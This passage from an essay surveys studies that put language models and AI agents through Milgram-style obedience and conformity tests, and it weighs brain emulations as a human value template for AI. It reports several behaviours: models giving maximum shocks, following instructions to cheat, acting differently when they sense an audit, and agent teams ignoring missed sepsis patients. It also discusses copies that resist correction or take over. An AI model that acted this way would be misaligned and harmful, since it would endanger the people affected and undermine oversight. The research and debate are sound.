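Pihlakas and Dagohoy write that most models reached or approached the last shock, which is true if each model is judged by its worst run. Across all runs, 30% ended with the last shock, compared with 20% in the condition nearest to Milgram's. Three models produced 63 of the 65 runs that ended with the last shock in that condition. On average, the 11 models stopped at about the seventh button.

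Gemma 3n obeyed to the end in 15 of 30 nearly identical runs. A single model can therefore produce the kind of split between obeying and refusing that Blass took as proof that people differ.

The condition accounts for about 2% of the variance in whether a run went to the end, compared with 23% for Milgram's versions by the same method. The model accounts for about 59%. Another 4% comes from models responding differently to the same change of condition. The remaining third is variation between runs of one model in one condition, which nobody can measure in people who take part only once. The same three models were the most obedient in all eight conditions.

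These shares can't be applied to people. Eleven models of different sizes from different companies probably differ more from one another than 40 men from New Haven do. The conditions also differed less than Milgram's, because all of them had an insistent experimenter.

Hiding a model's own earlier comments had a large effect on DeepSeek-V3, which went to the end in 7% of runs when it could reread them and in 55% when it couldn't. Across all the models, the rate rose from 25% to 36%. Automatic presses raised it by a similar amount, from 26% to 35%, and the shutdown threat made almost no difference. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that models tend to continue patterns already in the text, so a series of presses makes another press more likely, while a written doubt breaks the pattern. That would be a cruder mechanism than the one Milgram had in mind when he raised the shocks by only 15 volts at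 a time. The results fit this idea but don't establish it, because the experiment had no version that hid the earlier presses or asked for the strongest shock straight away.

Like Milgram's participants, models often protested and then complied. LFM2 typically first refused around the ninth button, but the experimenter had to insist only about twice, on average, before it finished. Pihlakas and Dagohoy say the logs contain many expressions of distress alongside button presses, though they haven't counted them. Some of the apparent obedience may also come from how the test handled replies. Up to 62% of replies from the two gpt-oss models were in a form the program couldn't read, and many of these were probably refusals. The program discarded them and prompted the model again, and sometimes the next reply was a press.

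### Eighty runs in Haifa

A team at the University of Haifa got a much higher rate. In CTech's 2026 interview *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes giving Milgram's scenario to Google's Gemini, the Chinese model Kimi and two versions of ChatGPT. The team told the models that a real student was in the next room and did not mention that the experiment was a simulation. The models continued to 450 volts in 79% of 80 runs.

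When the team later asked the models to judge what they had done, the models rated 450 volts as less moral than 300, and 300 as less moral than 15. Ben-Zion concludes that the models understood right from wrong "and still obeyed". The ratings show that a model can give a sound moral judgement and act against it, so asking a model for its moral views is a poor test of how it will act. But they are weak evidence of understanding, because anyone who has read about electric shocks could rank the three voltages. The models also gave the ratings after the act, as Milgram's participants did with their pain ratings.

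The 79% figure is less reliable than it sounds. When a model declined because it was an AI, the team told it to imagine that it was human, which comes close to asking it to play a character. The 80 runs also came from a few models rather than 80 separate participants, so the 95% confidence interval, about 69% to 86%, covers only what these models would do if the team ran them again in the same way. Ben-Zion gives one figure for all the models together, which could hide differences between them as large as those in the table.

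### Models that have read about Milgram

Researchers who repeat Milgram's experiment on people try to exclude anyone who knows about it, as the team behind the French game show did. Language models' training data almost certainly includes descriptions of the experiment, its results and decades of commentary, so a model that presses the last button may be reproducing the well-known outcome.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, used a language model to simulate Milgram's participants through all 30 shock levels. The simulated participants dropped out most sharply at 300 volts, when the learner stops cooperating. Milgram's participants also first refused at that level. The model might have matched people because it had learned how they behave or because its training data included Milgram's paper, so Aher and colleagues also wrote a scenario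 of harmful obedience that didn't resemble the original.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested the objection with other famous experiments, including Solomon Asch's conformity study. In that study, people say which of three lines matches a fourth after several actors have all given the same wrong answer. They follow the group in about a third of their answers. Bose ran the task on three models, sometimes presenting it as a routine group exercise and sometimes saying it replicated Asch's experiment.

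When the instructions didn't name the task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in 120 attempts. When they named Asch, it followed the group 83% of the time, sometimes stating the right answer first and then overriding it. Replacing the lines with invented symbols cut that to 39%. Two Llama models rarely followed the group, with or without the name. When Bose also told the larger one that it was warm, cooperative and valued harmony, it conformed 46% of the time on the named line task but only 4% on the invented symbols, which suggests it was recalling that particular experiment.

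Bose points out that the experiment's name might simply work as an instruction to conform. Giving the model the wrong experiment's name would help to separate the two explanations, but Bose hasn't yet done this. The study also left out Milgram's experiment, and four of its five main tests used a single model. Still, it shows that a famous experiment's name alone can produce a "human" result in a model that otherwise shows no sign of it.

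Neither of the 2026 Milgram studies compared a version that named the experiment with one that didn't, and a teacher, a learner and a row of shock buttons are easy to recognise even without the name. But if models were just reciting the known result, they should all have ended up near 65%, and in the table they range from 0% to 96%. A model that recognises the scene might also play the participant who refuses. Bose cites research in which models refused more when they seemed to detect an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised the request as unreal. In either case the model acts as if nobody is being hurt, and many of Milgram's obedient participants likewise said that the learner was not being hurt.

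### Pressure outside the famous experiments

Tests that look less like textbook experiments are less open to this objection. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six leading models to fill a gap in ordinary sentences, such as one about a surgeon who stays calm in a chaotic emergency room. They asked each model each question 100 times to see which words it favoured. Then they had the models choose from a set of words, first without seeing any other answers and then after seeing a list of invented participants who had all picked the same less favoured word.

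Ten participants raised the share of times the model chose the group's word by 49 percentage points on average when the word was one the model sometimes wrote itself. The rise was 30 points for words the model had never written but whose meaning was close, and zero for words that changed the meaning of the sentence. The models also ignored the group's answer in Bose's unnamed test, where it was plainly wrong. Much of this conformity is reasonable, since other people's answers are some evidence when several words would fit.

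Explicit pressure from an authority has made little difference to how often language models follow unsafe instructions in at least one realistic setting. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* added Milgram-style cues to unsafe medical requests. Without any mitigation, models gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time with no pressure and 16.0% of the time under an appeal to authority. The type of case mattered far more, with harmful answers in about 10% of written vignettes and in 44% to 49% of cases from real practice.

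Another study, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave models and people written instructions from somebody else. Both mostly complied when asked to be honest. When asked to cheat as much as possible, the models overwhelmingly complied, while people were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they earned money by complying. A plausible reason for the difference is that developers train models to do as they are asked. If so, a model's obedience rate reflects this training at least as much as the human writing it learned from.

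### Nine agents and one missing owner

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for diffusion of responsibility, which Darley and Latané had proposed to explain why people in groups fail to help. They compared a single AI agent (a model that can run programs and edit files) with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy managed the project, and the other eight each wrote a separate piece of the code.

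One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 septic patients among 100 would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose how many missed cases to accept for the sake of the budget.

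With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Capability doesn't explain the gaps in general, because in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

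Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs to find out why. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and so noticed the missed patients less often. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's. A single agent's program caught, on average, 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. The gap shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. They did not assign these behaviours at random, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

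On the sepsis task, having agents review one another's code did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't close it either. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anybody's work, helped a good deal with most models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making the agents more cautious without making them test more.

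The coders' behavior only partly resembles the failure of Darley and Latané's students to help a stranger having a seizure, because each coder, unlike the students, had been assigned one piece of the work and had good reason to keep to it. A closer parallel is the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 who stood in the cordon during deportations and later spoke as if they had not taken part. The sepsis task is better evidence than the shock machine in one respect, because it isn't a famous experiment with a known ending for the models to act out. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, though, so other model families may behave differently.

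### From a model to a copied person

A model that answers like people in familiar cases has not necessarily learned to think like them. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios on which models' ratings correlate almost perfectly with people's (r of 0.97 or more) and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. In one, a man who cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him" instead does it "to shave him". On a scale from -4 to 4, people's average rating of this scenario rose from -2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from -3.90 to -3.82. Across the 30 scenarios, people's ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42.

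Schröder and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained on about ten million answers from people in psychology experiments. Its ratings shifted by 1.25, hardly more than the 1.18 of the model it was built from, and the correlation between its ratings and people's on the changed scenarios was only 0.61. All these models are now old, and current ones might well notice the difference between shaming and shaving. The result is still a warning about the cruder kind of copy, an AI trained to predict what one particular person would do. Such a copy could match that person on every familiar question but respond differently in a situation that only looks familiar, and its developers might not find out until then.

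We can learn much less from these tests about whole brain emulations. A working emulation would act from the same causes as the original person, including the dread of seeming rude that kept some of Milgram's participants from leaving. Some language models obeyed even though they have no social standing to lose, so software can obey without that dread, and removing it from an emulation wouldn't guarantee refusal. But the percentages from these studies don't estimate how often an emulated person would go to 450 volts.

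The method would carry over to copied people better than the numbers would. Bose warns that repeated runs of one model are far more alike than any sample of people, which is a serious flaw in a study of people in general. It would not be a flaw in a study of one copied person, whom researchers could restart and test as often as they liked, if they were willing to treat a possibly conscious copy that way. They would still need situations that the original had never read about, because a copy of anyone who had taken introductory psychology would recognise the shock machine.

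## What the evidence means for using an ordinary person as an AI's value template

Nobody can yet test a copied person, so the debate over human templates has to rely on evidence about people. Supporters point out that a decent person already cares about others, so nobody has to program that in. Critics reply that people behave decently partly because of their circumstances, many of which a copy would lose.

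### Starting with human motives

Bostrom uses the term *augmentation* for taking a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more intelligent, rather than designing good motives from scratch. According to *Superintelligence 14*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, emulations would probably have human desires, at least at first. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), John Danaher explains that augmentation might look attractive if every other way of giving an AI good goals proved too difficult. But more intelligence could exaggerate a mind's flaws, so a procedure that would be wonderful if applied to Florence Nightingale might be a nightmare if applied to Hitler. It might also corrupt someone who started out good.

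A man who lives quietly in Hamburg and then takes part in massacres in Poland, as men in Reserve Police Battalion 101 did, is a harder case than Nightingale or Hitler. Anyone who judged him by his conduct at home would have approved him as a template.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that it would be safer to build a brain emulation before building a human-level AI from scratch. An emulation would already have compassion and other human safeguards, and psychologists and psychiatrists could examine it for antisocial tendencies. Eth also thinks a bad emulation would do less damage than a bad AI of another kind, because it would start at roughly human level, and none of the seven billion people then alive had taken over the world. The brain's messy design would probably also slow attempts to make the emulation smarter.

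Psychiatric screening could exclude many people like the 1% of Swedes who accounted for 63% of violent convictions. But the people who gave the strongest shocks in Milgram's laboratory were not, as far as anyone knows, antisocial. Zimbardo's team and Lovibond's team in Sydney both screened their men for stability, yet some guards in both studies were hostile.

### Why critics distrust a good copy

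Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* (2023), a LessWrong post, that nobody should trust a copied person who has superhuman abilities, because people are not aligned with one another. A person with human desires doesn't necessarily want other people's desires fulfilled. Most people have a conscience, but societies still need locks, police and courts, and these would not restrain a copy smart enough to get around them. He points out that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well.

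Autocrats are weak evidence about ordinary people, because people who seek total power and win it are already unusual. Dearnaley partly concedes this by calling them a possibly biased sample. In laboratory studies, power made ordinary people somewhat more selfish and contemptuous, which is much milder than how autocrats behave. But the participants had only a little power for a short time.

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whose values we could trust with control of the whole future. He thinks many people would do far better with it than an AI with arbitrary goals. But he points out that people now live together safely partly because checks and balances keep them from having to find out what others would do with such power. Nearly all the evidence on decent conduct comes from people whom somebody else could stop, so it leaves open how they would act if nobody could.

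Some AI safety researchers also worry that human values may be sensible in familiar circumstances and erratic far outside them, just as an image-recognition program can be accurate on pictures like those it learned from and wildly wrong on others. The studies of nurses give this some support. Nearly all of those told to give an overdose of an unfamiliar drug set out to do it, but few obeyed when they knew the drug and could talk to colleagues. Familiarity doesn't always protect people, though, since the men of Battalion 101 found killing easier once they were used to it.

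Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, expect a naive copy of the brain to reproduce human weaknesses along with human strengths, and they doubt that choosing an exemplary person such as Gandhi would solve this problem. They would rather copy only useful properties, such as the capacity for cooperation. This is sensible if those properties can be cleanly separated from the weaknesses. The obedience research gives some reason to doubt that they can, because the willingness to do one's part that makes people good colleagues may also keep them administering shocks in an obedience experiment.

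### A person's mind and a person's judgement

Developers could copy a person's whole mind, or record only the person's considered judgements about right and wrong and build another kind of AI to act on them. Milgram's participants show how different the results might be. He wrote that many told the experimenter they disapproved of shocking a man who objected, and then kept doing it. When he asked other people how far they would go, the average answer was a little under 150 volts.

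An AI that acted on people's stated judgements about Milgram's obedience experiment would stop at about the point where the learner first demands to be let out, but a faithful copy of a typical participant would probably go on to 450 volts. Many participants judged correctly what they ought to do but failed to do it with the experimenter beside them, and a record of their judgements might leave that failure out.

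Recording judgements would not help with people whose judgement is bad. A policeman who believed Nazi propaganda about Jews would have put that belief into the record. If Reicher and Haslam are right that people harm others for causes they identify with, a record of somebody's values would include those causes. So the case for recording judgements is stronger if participants obeyed out of embarrassment or deference than if they obeyed out of conviction.

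The timing of the questions would matter too. People who had gone to 450 volts were more likely to say afterwards that they had doubted that the shocks were real. The policemen who still spoke of Józefów with horror described the later deportations with detachment. People seem to adjust their opinions to fit what they have done, so developers would do better to ask somebody who hasn't yet given in to pressure.

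The opinions people state when calm also leave out feelings that sometimes stop them from doing harm. Several men at Józefów shot one or two victims and then physically could not continue, though some of them may have had no principled objection. A copy of their minds would include the revulsion that made them stop, but an AI built from their stated opinions would lack it.

Finally, somebody would have to build an AI that reliably acts on the record. The models in the Haifa experiment usually gave the strongest shock even though they rated it the least moral. A record also can't cover every case, so the AI would have to extend it to situations the person never considered. That brings back much of the difficulty of writing goals down, which copying a person was supposed to avoid.

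### What the copy would be doing

A copy that worked for a company or a government would take instructions, and Milgram's results are the closest evidence for how it would behave. In his first version, 26 of 40 people went to 450 volts under the experimenter's orders. When participants could choose the level themselves, 1 of 40 did. People's reluctance to hurt a stranger badly when they chose freely is the best argument for a human template, and their obedience when a scientist politely insisted is one of the best against it. The safety of a copied person would therefore depend heavily on who was giving the instructions.

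The low figure is only limited reassurance, because it comes from 40 people and the true rate could be as high as 13%. Milgram's participants also gained nothing by choosing stronger shocks. When Caspar and colleagues paid participants for each mild but real shock they gave, those who were free to choose gave about half of the shocks they could have.

If an AI copy of an ordinary person became much more capable than the people around it, nobody would be in a position to give it orders. The obedience results would then matter less and the results on power more. In Bendahan's experiment, a high honesty score didn't protect leaders from the effect of power. The stakes were small, and the leaders couldn't stop the researchers from ending the game. Zimbardo could also end his study on the sixth day, but nobody could stop a copy that controlled its own hardware.

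Once one copy of a person existed, making more would be easy. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, imagine a large team of copies working on the same problem without breaks. Each copy might leave the problem to the others, as many students did when they thought four other people could hear the seizure. Teams of identical language models have already behaved similarly. Copies of one person would probably also be bad at correcting each other. In Milgram's experiments, two defiant fellow teachers cut the obedience rate to 10%, but they were actors following a script. A group of identical minds is less likely to include someone who objects first.

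Some copies would also work unobserved, even if operators recorded everything the copies did. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. At that rate, a person would need nearly three years to follow, at normal speed, what a copy thought in one day. The evidence on unobserved conduct is mixed. Some people, including some with very high Honesty-Humility scores, will lie for a few euros when nobody can catch them. But employees were more likely to contact the owner of a lost wallet if it held more money, though they weren't entirely unobserved. An honest template would probably cheat less than most people, especially when it could easily picture the victim, but it might still cheat sometimes.

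### Pressures that would go and pressures that would come

A copy might escape some of the pressures that lead people to behave badly. Its designers could presumably spare it hunger and exhaustion. If it had backups, it might also have less fear of violence. That fear mattered a great deal in Rwanda, where attackers killed some Hutu who refused to join them.

Haste might matter less as well. The Princeton seminarians who had time to spare were far more likely to help than those who were late. A copy running 1,000 times faster than a person would have more than 80 minutes to think about a decision that a person has to make in five seconds. But it would lose this advantage if it worked mainly with other fast copies and had to meet their deadlines.

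A faithful copy would still hate to seem rude, so embarrassment would probably still put pressure on it. It would also face new pressures, because the people running the computer could threaten to switch it off, cut it off from everyone it knew or make it suffer. Feygin and colleagues warn that the original person would have no secrets left, since the staff could see every memory. An operator with that knowledge would know exactly how to flatter, frighten or shame the copy.

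An operator could also undo a refusal. Milgram's experimenter had to end the session once someone had resisted all four prods. The operator of a copy could restore it to the moment before it refused and try a different approach, and the copy would remember nothing. If the copy refused a harmful request 90% of the time and each attempt were independent, the operator would have an 88% chance of getting a yes within 20 attempts. A copy that refused on a firm principle might refuse every time, but one of the language models tested in the shock experiment obeyed in half of 30 nearly identical runs.

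Companies might add to the pressure by choosing which copies to run. Eth expects people to prefer copying somebody more ethical than themselves, but accepts that employers in a competitive market would select for profit. Hanson predicts that the resulting workers would be more patient and work-oriented than most people today and, less confidently, that they would be more law-abiding. Eth treats these traits as safety advantages, since such workers would make fewer mistakes. The same traits would also suit an employer who wanted harmful work done without argument.

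### One failure in a thousand

A person may meet a situation as strong as Milgram's only a few times in a lifetime. A widely used AI could meet many, so even a very low failure rate might not be low enough. Suppose the AI has a 0.1% chance of doing serious wrong on each occasion, and that the occasions are independent. Over 1,000 occasions, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

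| Chance of failure each time | Over 100 occasions | Over 1,000 occasions | Over 10,000 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the total risk over 1,000 occasions to 1%, the copy could fail only about once in 100,000 times. No study of people comes close to measuring a rate that low, and the 0.1% is only an illustration. Darley and Latané used the same arithmetic to calculate the chance that at least one witness helps, which rises with the number of witnesses. Here the arithmetic is alarming, because each added occasion raises the chance that the copy does harm at least once.

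The calculation changes if the failures aren't independent. Suppose one situation in 1,000 reliably defeats this particular mind, and 1,000 identical copies all face the same situation at once. Then 99.9% of the time none of them fails, and 0.1% of the time they all do. The average number of failures is one, as it would be with 1,000 independent minds. At least one of the independent minds will probably fail, but the chance that ten or more do is only about one in nine million, so hundreds of others can notice and object. When the identical copies fail, none of them is left to object.

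Real copies would fall in between, because each would soon have its own memories. Copying different people would help, but less than one might hope. Milgram's participants were strangers to one another, and in the standard version 25 of 40 still failed in the same way. But the other 15 refused, whereas a thousand copies of one obedient man might include no refusers.

Testing could find moral failures that occur only in particular situations. To be 95% confident that an AI copy of a person fails less than once in 1,000 times, researchers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. They could run these trials on a copy they could restart, but not on a living candidate. The result would apply only to the kinds of situations they tested.

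### Controlling the situation

If circumstances matter so much, designers could try to provide good ones. Some AI safety researchers suggest keeping copies of a person in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, with company, where outsiders can't manipulate them. The experiments suggest more specific measures. Designers could tell a copy explicitly that it may refuse, since Caspar's volunteers began to disobey only after the researchers mentioned the possibility. They could let it stop work without confronting anybody, because far fewer of Milgram's participants continued to the highest shock in versions that allowed this. They could also let it consult colleagues and take its time.

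These measures would probably help, but whoever controls the copy's circumstances is in the same position as the experimenter in Milgram's studies. Milgram controlled his participants' situation to pressure them to obey. Keeping the copy in good circumstances would therefore depend on the conduct of its operators, who are also ordinary people under pressure. If the copy became powerful enough to arrange its own circumstances, it would no longer depend on its designers to provide good ones.

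Supporters of emulation also propose copying many people instead of one, more than ten at first and eventually perhaps everyone. They expect that if a few copies turned out to be vicious, the others would band together and enforce norms, as people do now. But the kinder Stanford guards never stopped the cruel ones, and the policemen who refused to shoot at Józefów saved nobody. Hugh Thompson did save people at My Lai, where he had his own helicopter and crew and took no orders from the officers in the village. These cases suggest that copies would need similar independence to restrain each other, including computers that the others couldn't switch off.

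Carlsmith argues that having several powerful agents instead of one dictator is not enough if none of them is good, and that the good ones need enough power to protect themselves. Dearnaley doubts that any balance of power among copies would last, because some would improve themselves much faster than the rest. He proposes a legal system run by a well-aligned AI at least twice as smart as the smartest copy. If he is right, copying people can't be the way to make the first safe AI, because the copies would need a safe AI to police them.

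### Safer than the alternatives

A human template doesn't have to be perfect if every other way of building a powerful AI is worse. *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a 2011 mailing list message, calls human motivation messy and unreliable, "but also a fairly known factor". If AIs are smarter than people and have alien drives, relying on them to turn down chances to seize power seems extremely dangerous, according to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Most of the evidence favours an ordinary person over a mind whose goals nobody understands. Even at Józefów some men refused, and people who choose freely rarely do serious harm to strangers for no reason.

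Human motivation is a known factor only in situations where somebody has measured it. The Yale students who predicted how Americans would behave in Milgram's laboratory were badly wrong. Nobody has measured what an ordinary person does with power that no one can take away.

The alternatives to an ordinary person are also not all alien. Five of the 11 language models that Pihlakas and Dagohoy tested gave the last shock in fewer than 5% of runs, whereas 62.5% of Milgram's participants gave it in the standard version. The models may have recognised the experiment, and in another study models were much more willing than people to cheat when told to. Neither people nor current models are reliably better at refusing, so they have to be compared for each kind of pressure, and a bad result for one doesn't show that the other is safe.

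The harm an AI could do also depends on how much power it has. A human failure rate that is tolerable in one clerk may be intolerable in a system that does the work of a million clerks. An AI that is worse than an ordinary person but has little power could do less harm than an accurate copy of that person with a great deal of power.

### Choosing somebody who dislikes conflict

Feygin and colleagues give the most detailed advice on whom to copy. They would reject anyone who deviates significantly from normal behaviour, anyone with certain psychiatric diagnoses and anyone convicted of a violent crime. They want a donor (the person whose mind is copied) who is friendly, charitable, compassionate and averse to conflict, with characteristics "that could be considered passive".

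Passive people are probably less likely to start violence. But participants in Milgram's laboratory caused the worst harm by going along, and they could stop only by creating a conflict. In the French game show, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks, though the evidence for that link is weak. Dislike of conflict would therefore be a poor criterion for choosing whom to copy if the AI will take orders, but it might be a better one if nobody commands the AI.

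Other parts of the advice point the opposite way. Feygin and colleagues also want someone who strongly values *self-direction*, meaning independent thought and action, and is less attached to tradition and power. They choose self-direction because it is associated with life satisfaction, but it may matter more as a protection against harmful orders. Another value on the list they use, *conformity*, combines avoiding harm to others with avoiding breaches of social expectations. Milgram's experiment forced people to choose between the two, so a conformity score would not show which one a candidate would give up.

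Their selection procedure has a similar flaw. They would make the personality tests long and tedious, to discourage people who aren't keen enough to finish. This favours applicants who will carry on with an unpleasant task because researchers have asked them to. Shortlisted candidates would then live with each other and the research team, so that staff could see how the candidates naturally behave. Staff would learn much more this way than from a questionnaire, but living together in a friendly house would show them little about how a candidate would respond to a harmful order. To find out, they would have to look for occasions when the candidate had refused such an order, preferably more than one.

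Developers may hesitate to copy a habitual rebel, because they would want to be able to correct the copy or switch it off. Carlsmith assumes that people generally aren't *corrigible*, meaning that they wouldn't let others correct them or switch them off if they had the power to resist. But refusing to do harm is different from resisting control. Most of the policemen who wouldn't shoot at Józefów made no attempt to stop the others, and John Mark, the reluctant Stanford guard, never challenged the cruel ones. Their passivity was a moral failure, but in a very powerful AI it might be safer than a readiness to take over whenever the AI believed others were doing wrong. Developers might therefore look for someone who firmly refuses to take part in harm but doesn't try to take charge.
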